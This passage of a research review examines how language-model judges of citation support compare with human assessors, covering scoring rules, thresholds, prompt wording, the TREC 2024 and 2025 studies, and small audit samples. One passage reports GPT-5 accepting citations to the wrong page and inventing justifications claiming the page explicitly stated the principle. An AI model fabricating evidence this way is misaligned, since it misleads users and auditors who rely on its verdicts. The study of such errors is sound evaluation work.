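| Claude Opus 5 | 244 | 399 | 2 | 37.8% | 99.7% |
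| Kimi K3 | 219 | 424 | 4 | 33.8% | 99.4% |

The last two columns apply different rules to the same judge labels. The best and worst of these models are 45 points apart under the strict rule and less than one point apart under the lenient rule. The choice of judge matters much less than the choice of rule. When the researchers replaced their judge with two others, Claude Opus 5's strict rate ranged from 29.6% to 38.9%, while changing the rule moves it by 62 points.

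Partial support was unusually common here because the judge saw only the short quotations that each model had picked. For 345 of Claude Opus 5's partially supported claims, the quotation lacked a needed detail. A model then searched the guideline sections that Claude had read and found the missing evidence for 316 of these claims. A judge that reads whole pages should therefore find fewer claims partially supported, though the verdict on the rest still depends on the rule for turning partial support into yes or no.

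The rule for half-supported claims can also be hidden in the scoring code. Leung and colleagues asked for a score of 0 or 1, but the models that drafted their labels sometimes answered 0.5. At least one model did so in 29% of the 378 disputed decisions. The researchers counted any score of 0.5 or more as a pass, so half-supported claims passed even though the prompt didn't say they should. Requiring a score above 0.5 would have reversed those verdicts.

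### Choosing a threshold

A judge may also return a finer score s between 0 and 1, such as a probability of support. The auditor then chooses a threshold t and accepts the claim if s is at least t. The two error rates become functions of t:

$$\text{false acceptance rate}(t) = P(s \ge t \mid \text{unsupported})$$

$$\text{false rejection rate}(t) = P(s < t \mid \text{supported})$$

Raising the threshold can only lower the false acceptance rate or leave it unchanged, and it can only raise the false rejection rate or leave it unchanged. An invented judge might behave like this:

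| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 4% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 10% | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 25% | 84.5% |

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let a be the cost of a false acceptance and r the cost of a false rejection. If s is the true probability of support, accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − s)a and rejecting it has an expected cost of sr. Accepting is at least as good when

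$$s \ge \frac{a}{a + r}$$

The threshold for answering yes should be 0.5 if the auditor considers a false acceptance as bad as a false rejection, and 0.8 if they consider it four times as bad.

This calculation works only if the scores measure support and are calibrated, meaning that pages support about 80% of the claims that score 0.8. Xu and colleagues' judge instead gives its confidence, between 0 and 1, in the label it chose. A confidence of 0.9 in the label "omitted" is strong evidence against support, but a program that compared only the number with a threshold would accept the claim by mistake.

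Leung and colleagues report results only at a threshold of 0.5. Their judges mostly gave 0 or 1, with an occasional 0.5, so moving the threshold would have changed little except whether partial support counted as a yes. Tuning a threshold on this task requires a judge that gives finer scores and human-labelled claims for measuring both error rates.

### When relevance and support overlap

Leung and colleagues ask about relevance in a separate call. The judge has to consider whether the page discusses the same topic, whether it provides "supporting information for the claims" and whether the two are clearly connected. The second criterion is almost the same as the question in the support prompt. In the finite Taylor series example, the textbook page has the right topic but offers no supporting information, so either answer is defensible, though the intended one is "relevant".

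This overlap was the most frequent cause of disagreement over relevance among the models that drafted the labels, and relevance accounted for 263 of their 378 disputed decisions. All eight judges that the researchers then tested were too strict about relevance, calling between 42.9% and 72.0% of the pages relevant, against 79.3% in the gold labels, as one would expect if they sometimes required support as well. Leung and colleagues recommend separating the two criteria more sharply but did not test a revised prompt. An obvious revision would delete the question about supporting information and add that a page can be relevant even if it contradicts the claim.

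Model judges also make the opposite mistake and accept a claim because the page has the right topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), a study from Bloomberg, took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and changed only the page number within the cited case. One opinion cites page 364 of a case about casino investments for the principle that statements must be read in context. Verma changed the number to 371, a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page explicitly stated the principle. It invented a justification of this kind for about two-thirds of the changed citations it missed.

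### Tests of stricter instructions and rewording

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, with instructions to look for any quoted words on the page, to check the specific claim instead of the topic, and to describe the page as expressly stating something only if those words or a close paraphrase appear there. The prompt also includes a worked example of a wrong page from the right case. Across 14 model configurations and two sets of documents, the judges caught 6.5 to 35.5 percentage points more of the wrong pages but also rejected 1.0 to 24.7 points more of the valid citations. The table gives four of the results on court opinions, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two error rates.

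| Judge | False acceptance of wrong pages | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% → 33.8% | 11.2% → 22.7% | 63.6% → 71.8% |
| GPT-5 | 44.5% → 31.2% | 11.6% → 16.9% | 72.0% → 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% → 48.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 66.2% → 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% → 22.1% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 73.7% → 70.8% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical overall but not more selective. That seems too harsh, because balanced accuracy rose in 24 of the 28 comparisons, by just under 4 points on average over all 28, and the four declines were all in Gemini models. The stricter prompt could still add more errors than it removes where most citations are sound. Among 1,000 claims of which 900 are supported, GPT-5 would catch about 13 more unsupported claims with the stricter prompt but wrongly reject about 48 more supported ones.

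Verma changed the instructions and added the example at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much the example contributed. Xu and colleagues give their judge a worked example for each of the five labels, but they justify this with earlier research on prompting rather than a test of their own.

Rewording a prompt can change verdicts even when its meaning stays the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), a study from the freelancing marketplace Upwork, compared five wordings of a prompt that asks how well evidence supports an answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. It treated each wording as a rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Kappa averaged 0.69 over five models, ranging from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. In a separate check, repeating an identical prompt gave 0.89. People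 given varied wordings reached 0.80, though that figure also covers other judging tasks. Verdicts reduced to yes or no might be more stable, since a change from 4 to 5 counts as a disagreement in this study.

*JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found that rewording reduced agreement on all four of its general judging tasks, by 0.181 on a task with ordered ratings and by at most 0.057 on the others. This suggests that graded scales are more sensitive to wording, although the tasks differed in other ways. Subasic and colleagues recommend combining verdicts from several wordings. Asking all five wordings every time costs five times as much as a single prompt, but their selective method kept 86% of the gain in stability for only about twice as much. A cheaper precaution is to run a sample of claims through two or three wordings and report how much the support rate changes.

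### Reasoning, quotations and several claims at once

The judge can be told to reason before it answers. *InteGround* (2025) tested GPT-4o with a short instruction, a checklist, and a request to think step by step. With the two longer prompts, GPT-4o caught more cases of incomplete evidence but often rejected sufficient evidence. Neither improved on the short prompt overall, and in some domains they did significantly worse.

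Reasoning built into the model looks more useful. Verma ran GPT-5.4 both with reasoning off and with reasoning at high effort. With reasoning, the share of wrong pages it accepted fell from 51.5% to 40.2% on court opinions and from 36.0% to 18.0% on briefs. False rejections also fell slightly, by 2.5 and 0.2 points, whereas the stricter prompt had increased them.

The order of the output matters in principle because a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation written after the label can't change it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' judge writes its reasoning first, then copies the supporting words, then gives the label. Xu and colleagues' judge writes the label first. This probably matters less than it seems, since their model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, generates its reasoning before it begins its answer. Neither team isolated the effect of the order.

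They also did not isolate the effect of requiring a quotation. The clearest benefit of requiring one is that a program can check whether the quoted words are on the page, which would expose many of GPT-5's invented justifications. The same check works on quotations within the claim. When GPT-5 accepted a citation to the wrong page and the claim contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. A match shows only that the page contains the words, so the judge still has to decide whether they support the claim.

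Judging several claims in one call saves money. Xu and colleagues send all the claims from an overview together, an average of 13 claims with eight cited pages. Separate calls would send the same pages 13 times. But the judge may confuse two claims, or one verdict may influence the next. Leung and colleagues, who made a separate call for each claim and criterion, list the effect of batching as an open question. Auditors who batch claims can check for an effect by rejudging a sample one at a time and counting the verdicts that change.

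## The largest comparison with human judges: the TREC 2024 study

The largest comparison between a language model's verdicts and human labels comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of annual research contests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one of the 2024 contests, teams built systems that searched a fixed collection of web text and answered questions with citations. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels that NIST's assessors and GPT-4o gave to sentences from those answers. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to a current model's, but the findings about the human assessors are less outdated.

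### How the study worked

The study covered 45 submissions and 36 topics. The topics came from Bing's search logs and called for long answers, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships". Each system split its answer into sentences and cited passages for them, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long (roughly 80 to 160 words). A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the assessors read only the first because of the limited budget, and GPT-4o judged the same one. Both could judge a sentence unsupported when its evidence was in the second citation.

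The three labels were full support, partial support and no support. GPT-4o's prompt included a warning that fluent answers may contain slight inaccuracies and a suggestion to use the "according to" test, which Rashkin and colleagues had devised for people to use. GPT-4o had to reply with only the label, without reasoning or a quotation.

The assessors labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch for 22 topics. For the other 14 topics, they could see GPT-4o's label for each of the 4,165 pairs they labelled.

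### Agreement from scratch

The team's shorter conference paper, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), gives the share of pairs that received each combination of labels. The totals here are sums of its figures.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
| Partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
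| Full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| Total | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

GPT-4o and the human assessors agreed exactly on 56.0% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33. Most disagreements were one step apart, and only 7.4% of pairs were labeled "full" by one and "none" by the other. GPT-4o gave the higher label in 30.8% of pairs and the lower one in 13.2%. The assessors chose "none" almost twice as often as GPT-4o did.

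### From three labels to two

Under the lenient rule, which accepts partial support, the assessor and GPT-4o agree if both chose "none" or if neither did:

$$p_o = 0.137 + (0.119 + 0.098 + 0.089 + 0.304) = 0.747$$

The agreement expected by chance comes from the totals in the table, 34.7% and 18.0% for "none" and 65.3% and 82.0% for the rest:

$$p_e = 0.347 \times 0.180 + 0.653 \times 0.820 = 0.598$$

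$$\kappa = \frac{0.747 - 0.598}{1 - 0.598} = 0.37$$

Under the strict rule, they agree if both chose "full" or if neither did:

$$p_o = 0.304 + (0.137 + 0.151 + 0.028 + 0.119) = 0.739$$

$$p_e = 0.408 \times 0.461 + 0.592 \times 0.539 = 0.507$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.739 - 0.507}{1 - 0.507} = 0.47$$

Raw agreement is nearly the same under both rules, but the errors are very different. The table takes the assessors' labels as gold.

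| | Any support counts | Only full support counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| False acceptance rate | 60.5% | 26.5% |
| False rejection rate | 6.6% | 25.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.4% | 74.0% |
| Support rate according to the assessors | 65.3% | 40.8% |
| Support rate according to GPT-4o | 82.0% | 46.1% |

With the lenient rule, GPT-4o accepts three in five of the sentences that the assessors considered wholly unsupported. Agreement still reaches 74.7% because most sentences have at least some support. The strict rule suits GPT-4o better and also brings the support rate within 5.3 points of the assessors' figure. That closeness is partly luck, because about a quarter of the verdicts on each side are wrong and the errors largely cancel out.

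### When assessors saw the model's label first

For the 14 topics on which the assessors could see GPT-4o's label, exact agreement was 72.1%. This is not necessarily the better estimate, because it may partly measure GPT-4o's influence on the assessors. People who see a label before deciding may adopt it when the case is close, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

The pattern of disagreements fits this explanation. One-step disagreements fell from 36.6% of pairs when assessors worked from scratch to 20.4% when they saw GPT-4o's labels, while disagreements between "full" and "none" stayed about the same (7.4% and 7.6%). Assessors working from scratch agreed with 33% of GPT-4o's "partial" labels, the vaguest of the three, but those who saw the labels agreed with 59%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that assessors tended to go along with GPT-4o unless it had made an obvious mistake.

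Anchoring seems the more likely cause of most of the rise. A more favourable explanation is that a label of "full support" might have prompted assessors to look again and find evidence they had missed. In that case, assessors who saw the label should have answered "none" for fewer of the sentences that GPT-4o called fully supported than assessors who worked from scratch did. Both groups answered "none" for 12.8% of them.

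However, this was not a controlled experiment, because the two conditions used different topics. GPT-4o gave somewhat fewer "partial" labels on the 14 topics, which should make agreement easier. Reweighting the from-scratch results to the same mix of GPT-4o's labels raises agreement only from 56.0% to 57.4%, so the mix explains little of the 16-point gap. The topics may still have differed in difficulty or in who assessed them. A better test would use one set of pairs and show assessors GPT-4o's label for a random half.

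The same problem affects any benchmark whose gold labels come from people correcting a model's drafts. Such a benchmark will overstate the accuracy of the model that wrote the drafts, and probably of similar models.

### Why the rankings agreed when the verdicts didn't

Thakur and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o would put the 45 systems in the same order as the assessors. They scored each system by weighted precision, which gives a cited sentence 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and 0 for none, and then takes the average. They compared the two orders with Kendall's tau:

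$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here n is the number of systems, C is the number of pairs of systems that both judges rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. With 45 systems there are 990 pairs.

On the topics labelled from scratch, tau was 0.884, so GPT-4o and the assessors ordered about 94% of the pairs the same way, even though they agreed on only 56% of single labels. This is partly because each system's score averages about 150 labels, so a sentence that GPT-4o marks too high is often offset by one that it marks too low. The remaining errors were mostly in one direction and raised the scores of all 45 systems. Over all labels, GPT-4o's average score was 0.64 and the assessors' was 0.53. Adding a similar amount to every score doesn't change the order. The systems also differed widely in quality,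 and even a poor judge can separate systems that are far apart. Most of the assessors' scores lay between 0.13 and 0.79.

Systems with similar scores are harder to rank. Two submissions from the same team, neurag and neuragfix, scored 0.644 and 0.569 with the assessors but 0.735 and 0.737 with GPT-4o. A developer relying on GPT-4o would have concluded the two versions were equally good. For the scores of individual answers, each from one system on one topic, tau fell to 0.47.

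One submission, webis-manual, ranked last on the assessors' scores (0.079) but 19th on GPT-4o's (0.702). The gap is probably due to the two scores covering different text rather than to differing judgments, since the published results list an average of 1.7 sentences per answer for the assessors' score and 14.1 for GPT-4o's.

Better agreement on single labels does not guarantee better agreement on rankings. On the 14 topics where assessors saw GPT-4o's labels, exact agreement was higher but tau was lower, at 0.792. Fewer topics mean fewer labels per system, so chance has more influence on each score. A high tau is good evidence that a model can help an audit rank search engines with clearly different support rates, but poor evidence that it can help a chatbot decide which sentences to delete, where each wrong verdict removes a supported sentence or keeps an unsupported one.

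### Who was right when they disagreed

Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors are really the assessors' errors. To find out how often, Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled about 15 disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors from each topic, 537 in all. One independent person and another model, Llama 3.1 405B, each labelled them from scratch. Llama was given the same prompt as GPT-4o.

| Agreement on the disputed pairs | With GPT-4o | With the first assessor |
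|---|---|---|
| Independent person, from-scratch topics | 51%, kappa 0.29 | 31%, kappa −0.03 |
| Independent person, topics with the label shown | 52%, kappa 0.27 | 37%, kappa 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, from-scratch topics | kappa 0.60 | kappa −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, topics with the label shown | kappa 0.46 | kappa −0.06 |

The independent person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor. In the remaining 18% of from-scratch disagreements they matched neither.

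The assessors made two kinds of mistake. They sometimes missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, one sentence stated that Swift's first Hollywood romance, with Joe Jonas, was age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage gives both ages as 19 and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", yet the assessor chose "none". Assessors also sometimes found support that wasn't there. Another sentence stated that Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after breaking up with Conor Kennedy. The assessor chose "full", but the passage is the introduction to an article about her boyfriends and doesn't mention Styles. The researchers suspect that the assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew about a topic. Since these mistakes occurred on passages of around 100 words, people who check whole web pages probably miss more evidence.

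GPT-4o's mistakes were different:

- It confused terms with similar meanings, such as "police" and "security specialists".
- It overlooked part of a sentence, often the end, and so answered "full" too readily.
- It answered "partial" when the passage shared the sentence's theme but supported none of it.

Not all of the corrections are clear-cut. One sentence stated that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety. The passage reports this only about John Mayer, and GPT-4o answered "partial". The researchers count "full" as the correct answer, but a strict reader could reasonably choose "partial" too.

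A sample made up only of disagreements can't show how accurate the assessor or GPT-4o is, because it leaves out every pair that both got right and every pair on which both made the same mistake. The kappa of −0.03 therefore doesn't mean that the assessor's labels were no better than chance across the whole study.

The sample can show whether the assessor or GPT-4o agreed more often with the independent person overall. Where the assessor and GPT-4o gave the same label, the independent person must match both or neither, so those pairs can't change the difference between them. The disputed pairs were 44% of the from-scratch set, and GPT-4o's lead on them was 20 points. Over the whole set, GPT-4o's rate of agreement with the independent person would be about 0.44 × 20 ≈ 9 percentage points higher than the assessor's.

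This result depends on one person's standard of support. The independent person chose "full" for 50% of the sample, while the assessors chose "none" for 47%. GPT-4o had given the higher label in about 70% of the from-scratch disagreements, so a lenient person would have tended to agree with it, however carefully they read. A stricter person might have favoured the assessors. The examples show that some assessors misread passages, but separating misreading from strictness would require several more people to label the sample. Llama's agreement with GPT-4o adds little evidence, because both models labelled about half of the sample "partial" and may share a tendency to choose that label.

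Thakur and colleagues conclude that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. Their evidence supports this when the goal is to rank systems. For single verdicts, it mainly shows that one trained assessor's label is a weak gold standard, so GPT-4o's accuracy and errors are both uncertain.

### Results from TREC 2025

The contest's organisers repeated the comparison a year later with GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model ranked the systems much as NIST's assessors did on 17 topics, with more variation on individual topics. Over the 55 submissions that both scored, the weighted precision it gave averaged about 13 points above the assessors', similar to GPT-4o's 11 points over all labels in 2024. The model scored one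 submission 31 points higher than the assessors did (0.80 instead of 0.49) and another only 4 points higher (0.79 instead of 0.75), which reversed the order of the two.

Another 2025 contest, RAGTIME, used news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, needed 25,032 labels but received only 17,071 from the assessors because of a mistake in assigning the work. They used GPT-5 mini to label the rest, and tested it on 1,000 pairs that people had already labelled, split evenly between supported and unsupported, with only full support counted as support. Precision was 0.815 and recall 0.814, which, given the even split, means a balanced accuracy of about 81% and a kappa of about 0.63.

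GPT-4o's figures under the same strict rule were 74% and 0.47. The documents, languages and assessors all differed, so we can't credit the improvement to the model alone. The coordinators checked a small sample of the assessors' labels and agreed with them about as often as GPT-5 mini did. If that holds in a larger sample, a better judge might not score much higher against these labels.

RAGTIME also had an automatic scoring system, Auto-ARGUE, which used the older Llama 3 70B as its judge. Its ranking of systems by support had a tau of 0.663 with the human ranking, well below GPT-4o's 0.884 in 2024. The submission it rated best supported, with 97.1% of sentences passing, had a human score of 47.5%, lower than 20 other submissions. The human scores include the labels that GPT-5 mini filled in. High agreement on rankings in one contest does not guarantee high agreement with a different judge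 and different systems.

The entailment model that Tran and colleagues entered in a later contest on the RAGTIME data also matched people better on rankings than on finer judgements. Its tau with the human ranking, which also took account of how much each report covered, was 0.559, but its topic-level correlation was only 0.168. Ranking the reports by length alone gave a tau of 0.222, a more useful baseline than zero. The organisers of TREC Auto-Judge, a contest for automatic judges, plan to measure both how well each judge ranks systems and how well its grades for individual reports match people's.

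## How audits check their judges against people

For the TREC study, NIST's assessors labelled 6,742 pairs from scratch. Most audits of AI search and research agents have much smaller budgets, so the researchers run a judge over thousands of claims, ask a few people to label 70 to 300 of them, and report how often the people and the judge agreed. In six studies from 2026, agreement ranged from 69% to 98%.

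Five of these studies appeared in earlier sections. The sixth, *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), scored citations in Chinese legal research reports and had legal professionals check the judge. The table lists the studies roughly from lowest to highest agreement. A dash marks a missing entry.

| Study | Judge | Sample | Choice of claims | What annotators saw | Labels | Agreement among people | Agreement with the judge |
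|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 claims | Random | Excerpts from the cited sources | 2 | – | 69% on full support, 75% on single citations |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | 102 and 101 claims | Half accepted and half rejected by Gemini | – | 7, merged into 2 | 87.8% (49 claims) | 80.4–90.2% with annotator 1, 90.1–95.0% with annotator 2 |
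| Li and colleagues, laws | A language model | 204 citations | A sample of the judge's verdicts | The claim, its context and the source text | 6 | 88.2%, kappa 0.83 | 86.3%, kappa 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues, court cases | A language model | 67 citations | A sample of the judge's verdicts | The claim, its context and the source text | 6 | – | 95.5%, kappa 0.92 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70 claims | By verdict: 30 full, 30 partial, 10 neither | The claim and its quotations | 3 | 91.4%, kappa 0.85 | 91.4% and 88.6%, kappa 0.86 and 0.81 |
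| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o mini | 200 citations | By verdict: 100 supported, 100 spread over four kinds of failure | – | 5 | Alpha 0.81 | 90.5%, kappa 0.86 |
| Xu and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 100 claims | By verdict: 20 for each label | References that the judge had matched to the claim | 5 | Kappa 0.94 | 98% |

Alpha here is Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters.

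Two of the studies also publish agreement figures that mostly measure something other than support. *Verified Misguidance* reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 for five tasks, but only one of them, with a kappa of 0.86, compares the citing sentence with the source. The other four classify the user's query by intent or the cited source by purpose, subject and type of publisher. Li and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.82 over six checks, including whether the cited law or case exists (a database lookup for laws) and whether the report describes it faithfully. The table uses only their check of whether the source supports the claim that cites it.

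The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the judges, because the studies differ in which claims they checked, what the annotators could read, how many labels they had and how clear the claims were. Each of these differences can change agreement by several points.

### What 98 out of 100 means

Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Nearly 30% of the sites cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

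In the median overview, the judge marked 93.3% of claims as supported by the cited pages. It marked fewer than half as supported in 205 overviews (2.7%), and none in 64. Excluding the climate category, which had out-of-date weather readings, support ranged from 76.9% of claims in jobs and education to 94.8% in health. These figures, and the overall 11.0% unsupported, depend on one model's verdicts on 98,020 claims, of which people checked 100.

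The researchers picked 20 verdicts for each of the judge's five labels. Two annotators relabelled them separately and then settled their differences. Their final labels matched the judge's on 98 of the 100 verdicts. The two mistakes were a "clear" and a "vague" verdict, both too generous.

Taking the same number of verdicts from each label is a reasonable way to learn about rare labels, since a random sample of 100 would have included only one or two "ambiguous" verdicts and about three "incorrect" ones. But the 98% figure weights every label equally, although 84.6% of all claims were labelled "clear" and 1.4% "ambiguous". When Xu and colleagues weight the results by how common each label is, the judge's estimated accuracy falls to 95.6%.

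Weighting doesn't solve a larger problem. The check starts from a verdict and measures how often that verdict is right. An auditor also needs the false acceptance rate, which starts from the unsupported claims instead:

$$P(\text{verdict is right} \mid \text{verdict}) \quad \text{is not} \quad P(\text{judge accepts} \mid \text{claim is unsupported})$$

Any unsupported claims that the judge missed are among the 87,204 it accepted, and the annotators looked at only 40 of those.

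One error in a sample of 20 "clear" verdicts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 25% for the error rate. Across all 82,933 "clear" verdicts, that would mean about 100 to 20,600 wrong labels. The judge rejected 10,816 claims in total, so the wrong "clear" verdicts could outnumber the rejected claims.

A wrong label affects the 11.0% only if it moves a claim between supported and unsupported. "Clear" and "vague" both count as supported, while "ambiguous", "incorrect" and "omitted" count as unsupported. The paper doesn't give the corrected labels for the two mistakes, but both verdicts were too generous. The claim labeled "vague" therefore seems to have been unsupported. The claim labeled "clear" may have been either "vague" or unsupported.

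The next table shows what the false acceptance rate would be for both possibilities if every rejection was right and one in 20 "vague" verdicts should have been a rejection. The second assumption adds 214 missed claims to each row.

| The mistaken "clear" verdict | Share of "clear" verdicts that are really unsupported | Unsupported claims missed | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have been "vague" | 0% (0 of 20) | 214 | 2% |
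| Should have been "vague" | 16.8% (top of the 95% interval for 0 of 20) | about 14,200 | 57% |
| Should have been a rejection | 5% (1 of 20) | about 4,360 | 29% |
| Should have been a rejection | 24.9% (top of the 95% interval for 1 of 20) | about 20,800 | 66% |

The judge may have missed as few as 2% of the unsupported claims, but the same 100 labels are also consistent with it missing more than half. Another study suggests that 2% is too low. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Grok 4.1 Fast missed 7 of the 46 claims that one annotator considered unsupported, or 15%. That study used a different prompt and checked claims against YouTube videos, so the rate may not apply to web pages.

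The same study reports that Gemini 3 Flash missed none of those 46 claims, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy because the researchers had balanced the sample using Gemini's own verdicts. The published counts imply that Gemini accepted 50 of the 101 claims and the annotator agreed with all 50. With a sample that small, the true error rate among accepted claims could still be as high as 7.1%. Gemini accepted 94% of claims on general-knowledge questions, so at that rate it would have wrongly accepted 6.7% of all those claims, more than the 6.0% it rejected.

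Choosing claims by Gemini's verdicts also biases the comparison with the other two judges. The sample heavily over-represents unsupported claims that Gemini caught and Grok missed, and includes very few that Grok caught and Gemini missed, so Gemini looks better at catching unsupported claims than it is. The sample also over-represents supported claims that Gemini wrongly rejected, which makes Gemini look more prone to false alarms than it is.

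Audits often use small samples. Onweller and colleagues, who scored the citations in research agents' reports, reviewed 50 to 100 judgments. A review of that size can reveal that a judge is wrong a third of the time. But a judge that makes no mistakes in 100 verdicts could still have an error rate of up to 3.6%, which is high when the auditor is looking for the few claims that are unsupported.

### How the number of labels changes agreement

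Zhang, Chen and colleagues publish the full tables of human labels against verdicts, so readers can merge the three labels into two and recalculate agreement on the same 70 claims.

| Labels compared | Agreement with annotator 1 | Agreement with annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full, partial, neither | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Full support or not (strict rule) | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| Any support or not (lenient rule) | 97.1% | 95.7% |

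Agreement ranges from 88.6% to 97.1% across the rows, even though the judge and the people are the same in each. The tables also show that both annotators confirmed all 30 verdicts of full support and that the judge was stricter in every disagreement. This fits its instructions to give less credit when in doubt. The sample therefore contains no false acceptances under the strict rule, but 30 correct verdicts can't rule out an error rate of up to 11.6% among accepted claims.

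Merging labels also raises agreement in Li and colleagues' study. On laws, the judge and the legal expert chose the same label for 86.3% of citations. The benchmark then converts the labels to points, giving half a point for either "partially supports" or "overextended inference", and the two agreed on points 94.6% of the time. Agreement on points is the relevant measure for the benchmark's scores, but a lawyer who wants to know what is wrong with a citation needs the figure for labels.

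An agreement figure is most useful when it measures the same decision as the audit's main result. *Verified Misguidance* reports a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and people across five labels, but its main result, a failure rate of 30.6%, counts only citing sentences given one of two labels. These are "fabricated", meaning that the source contains nothing like what the sentence says, and "misattributed", meaning that the source has only loosely related material. A sentence that reverses what its source concludes is labelled "contradicted" and doesn't count as a failure. The kappa therefore doesn't measure how well the judge and people agree on which sentences fail.

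### When annotators see only what the judge picked

For each claim, Xu and colleagues' judge lists the relevant pages among the eight or so that the overview cites. The annotators worked from these "matched references", so they could catch cases where the judge wrongly assessed a listed page, but they were unlikely to notice a relevant page it had left out.

The pages cited for the claim about *Good Grief* disagree on the film's year. If the judge had used only the Netflix page, it would have answered "clear" instead of "ambiguous" and listed that page alone. An annotator who read only the Netflix page would have agreed, and the check would have recorded the wrong verdict as correct.

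The problem is worse for "omitted" verdicts. The prompt tells the judge to return an empty list of references when no page mentions the claim. If the annotators received only what the judge returned, they had nothing to read for these 20 verdicts and little basis for disagreeing. A perfect score on "omitted" would then be very weak evidence about false rejections. "Omitted" makes up 63% of the judge's rejections, so this gap matters for the 11.0% figure.

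Limited reading may also help explain why the two annotators agreed so well with each other. Their kappa was 0.94, while the other studies in the table report 0.81 to 0.85 between human annotators. Searching eight pages for a fact is harder than deciding whether a selected page contains it, and people who search separately will sometimes find different evidence.

Having annotators read only short excerpts isn't always a flaw, because the judge may read only those excerpts too. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' study, the annotators and the judge both read only a few quotations, chosen by the model that wrote the answer. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* likewise gave people and the judge the same task, using excerpts supplied by the research agents. Both studies' results apply to judges that read short excerpts, and they may be too favourable for a judge that has to find the evidence in a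 long page.

The judge's opinion can also influence annotators, as it probably did at TREC when assessors saw GPT-4o's labels first. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* reports a small experiment on a related task, judging whether each passage of a report was relevant to the user's question. Experts reviewed 151 passages on which they had disagreed with the judge, and saw the judge's reasoning where it was available. They kept their original answer only 15–17% of the time, and otherwise switched to the judge's answer or called the difference subjective. Experts who knew less about the topic switched more often.

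Some of those switches must have been real corrections, because a second look can reveal something the expert missed. In other cases, the expert may have deferred to a confident explanation. Auditors can't tell corrections from deference if they show people the judge's reasoning before those people record an answer.

### How well people agree with one another

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, GPT-5.2 agreed with annotator 1 on 82.4% of claims and with annotator 2 on 94.1%. The prompt and the method of choosing claims were the same for both, so the 12-point gap came from the annotators and the particular claims they judged. In 12 of its 18 disagreements with annotator 1, GPT-5.2 rejected a claim that the annotator accepted. The researchers attribute these rejections to GPT-5.2's strict use of the "overstated" label.

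Disagreement among people also limits how well any judge can score. The two annotators in that study gave the same answer on 43 of the 49 claims they both labelled, or 87.8%. Suppose that each claim has one right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1 - q)^2 = 0.878 \quad \Rightarrow \quad q \approx 0.935$$

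A perfect judge would then agree with either annotator only about 93.5% of the time. Gemini's scores of 90.2% and 95.0% are close to that limit, but Grok's 80.4% agreement with annotator 1 suggests real mistakes or a different standard of support. The limit is uncertain because, with only 49 claims, the true agreement between annotators could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. The annotators may also make some of the same mistakes, which would make them less accurate than the formula implies.

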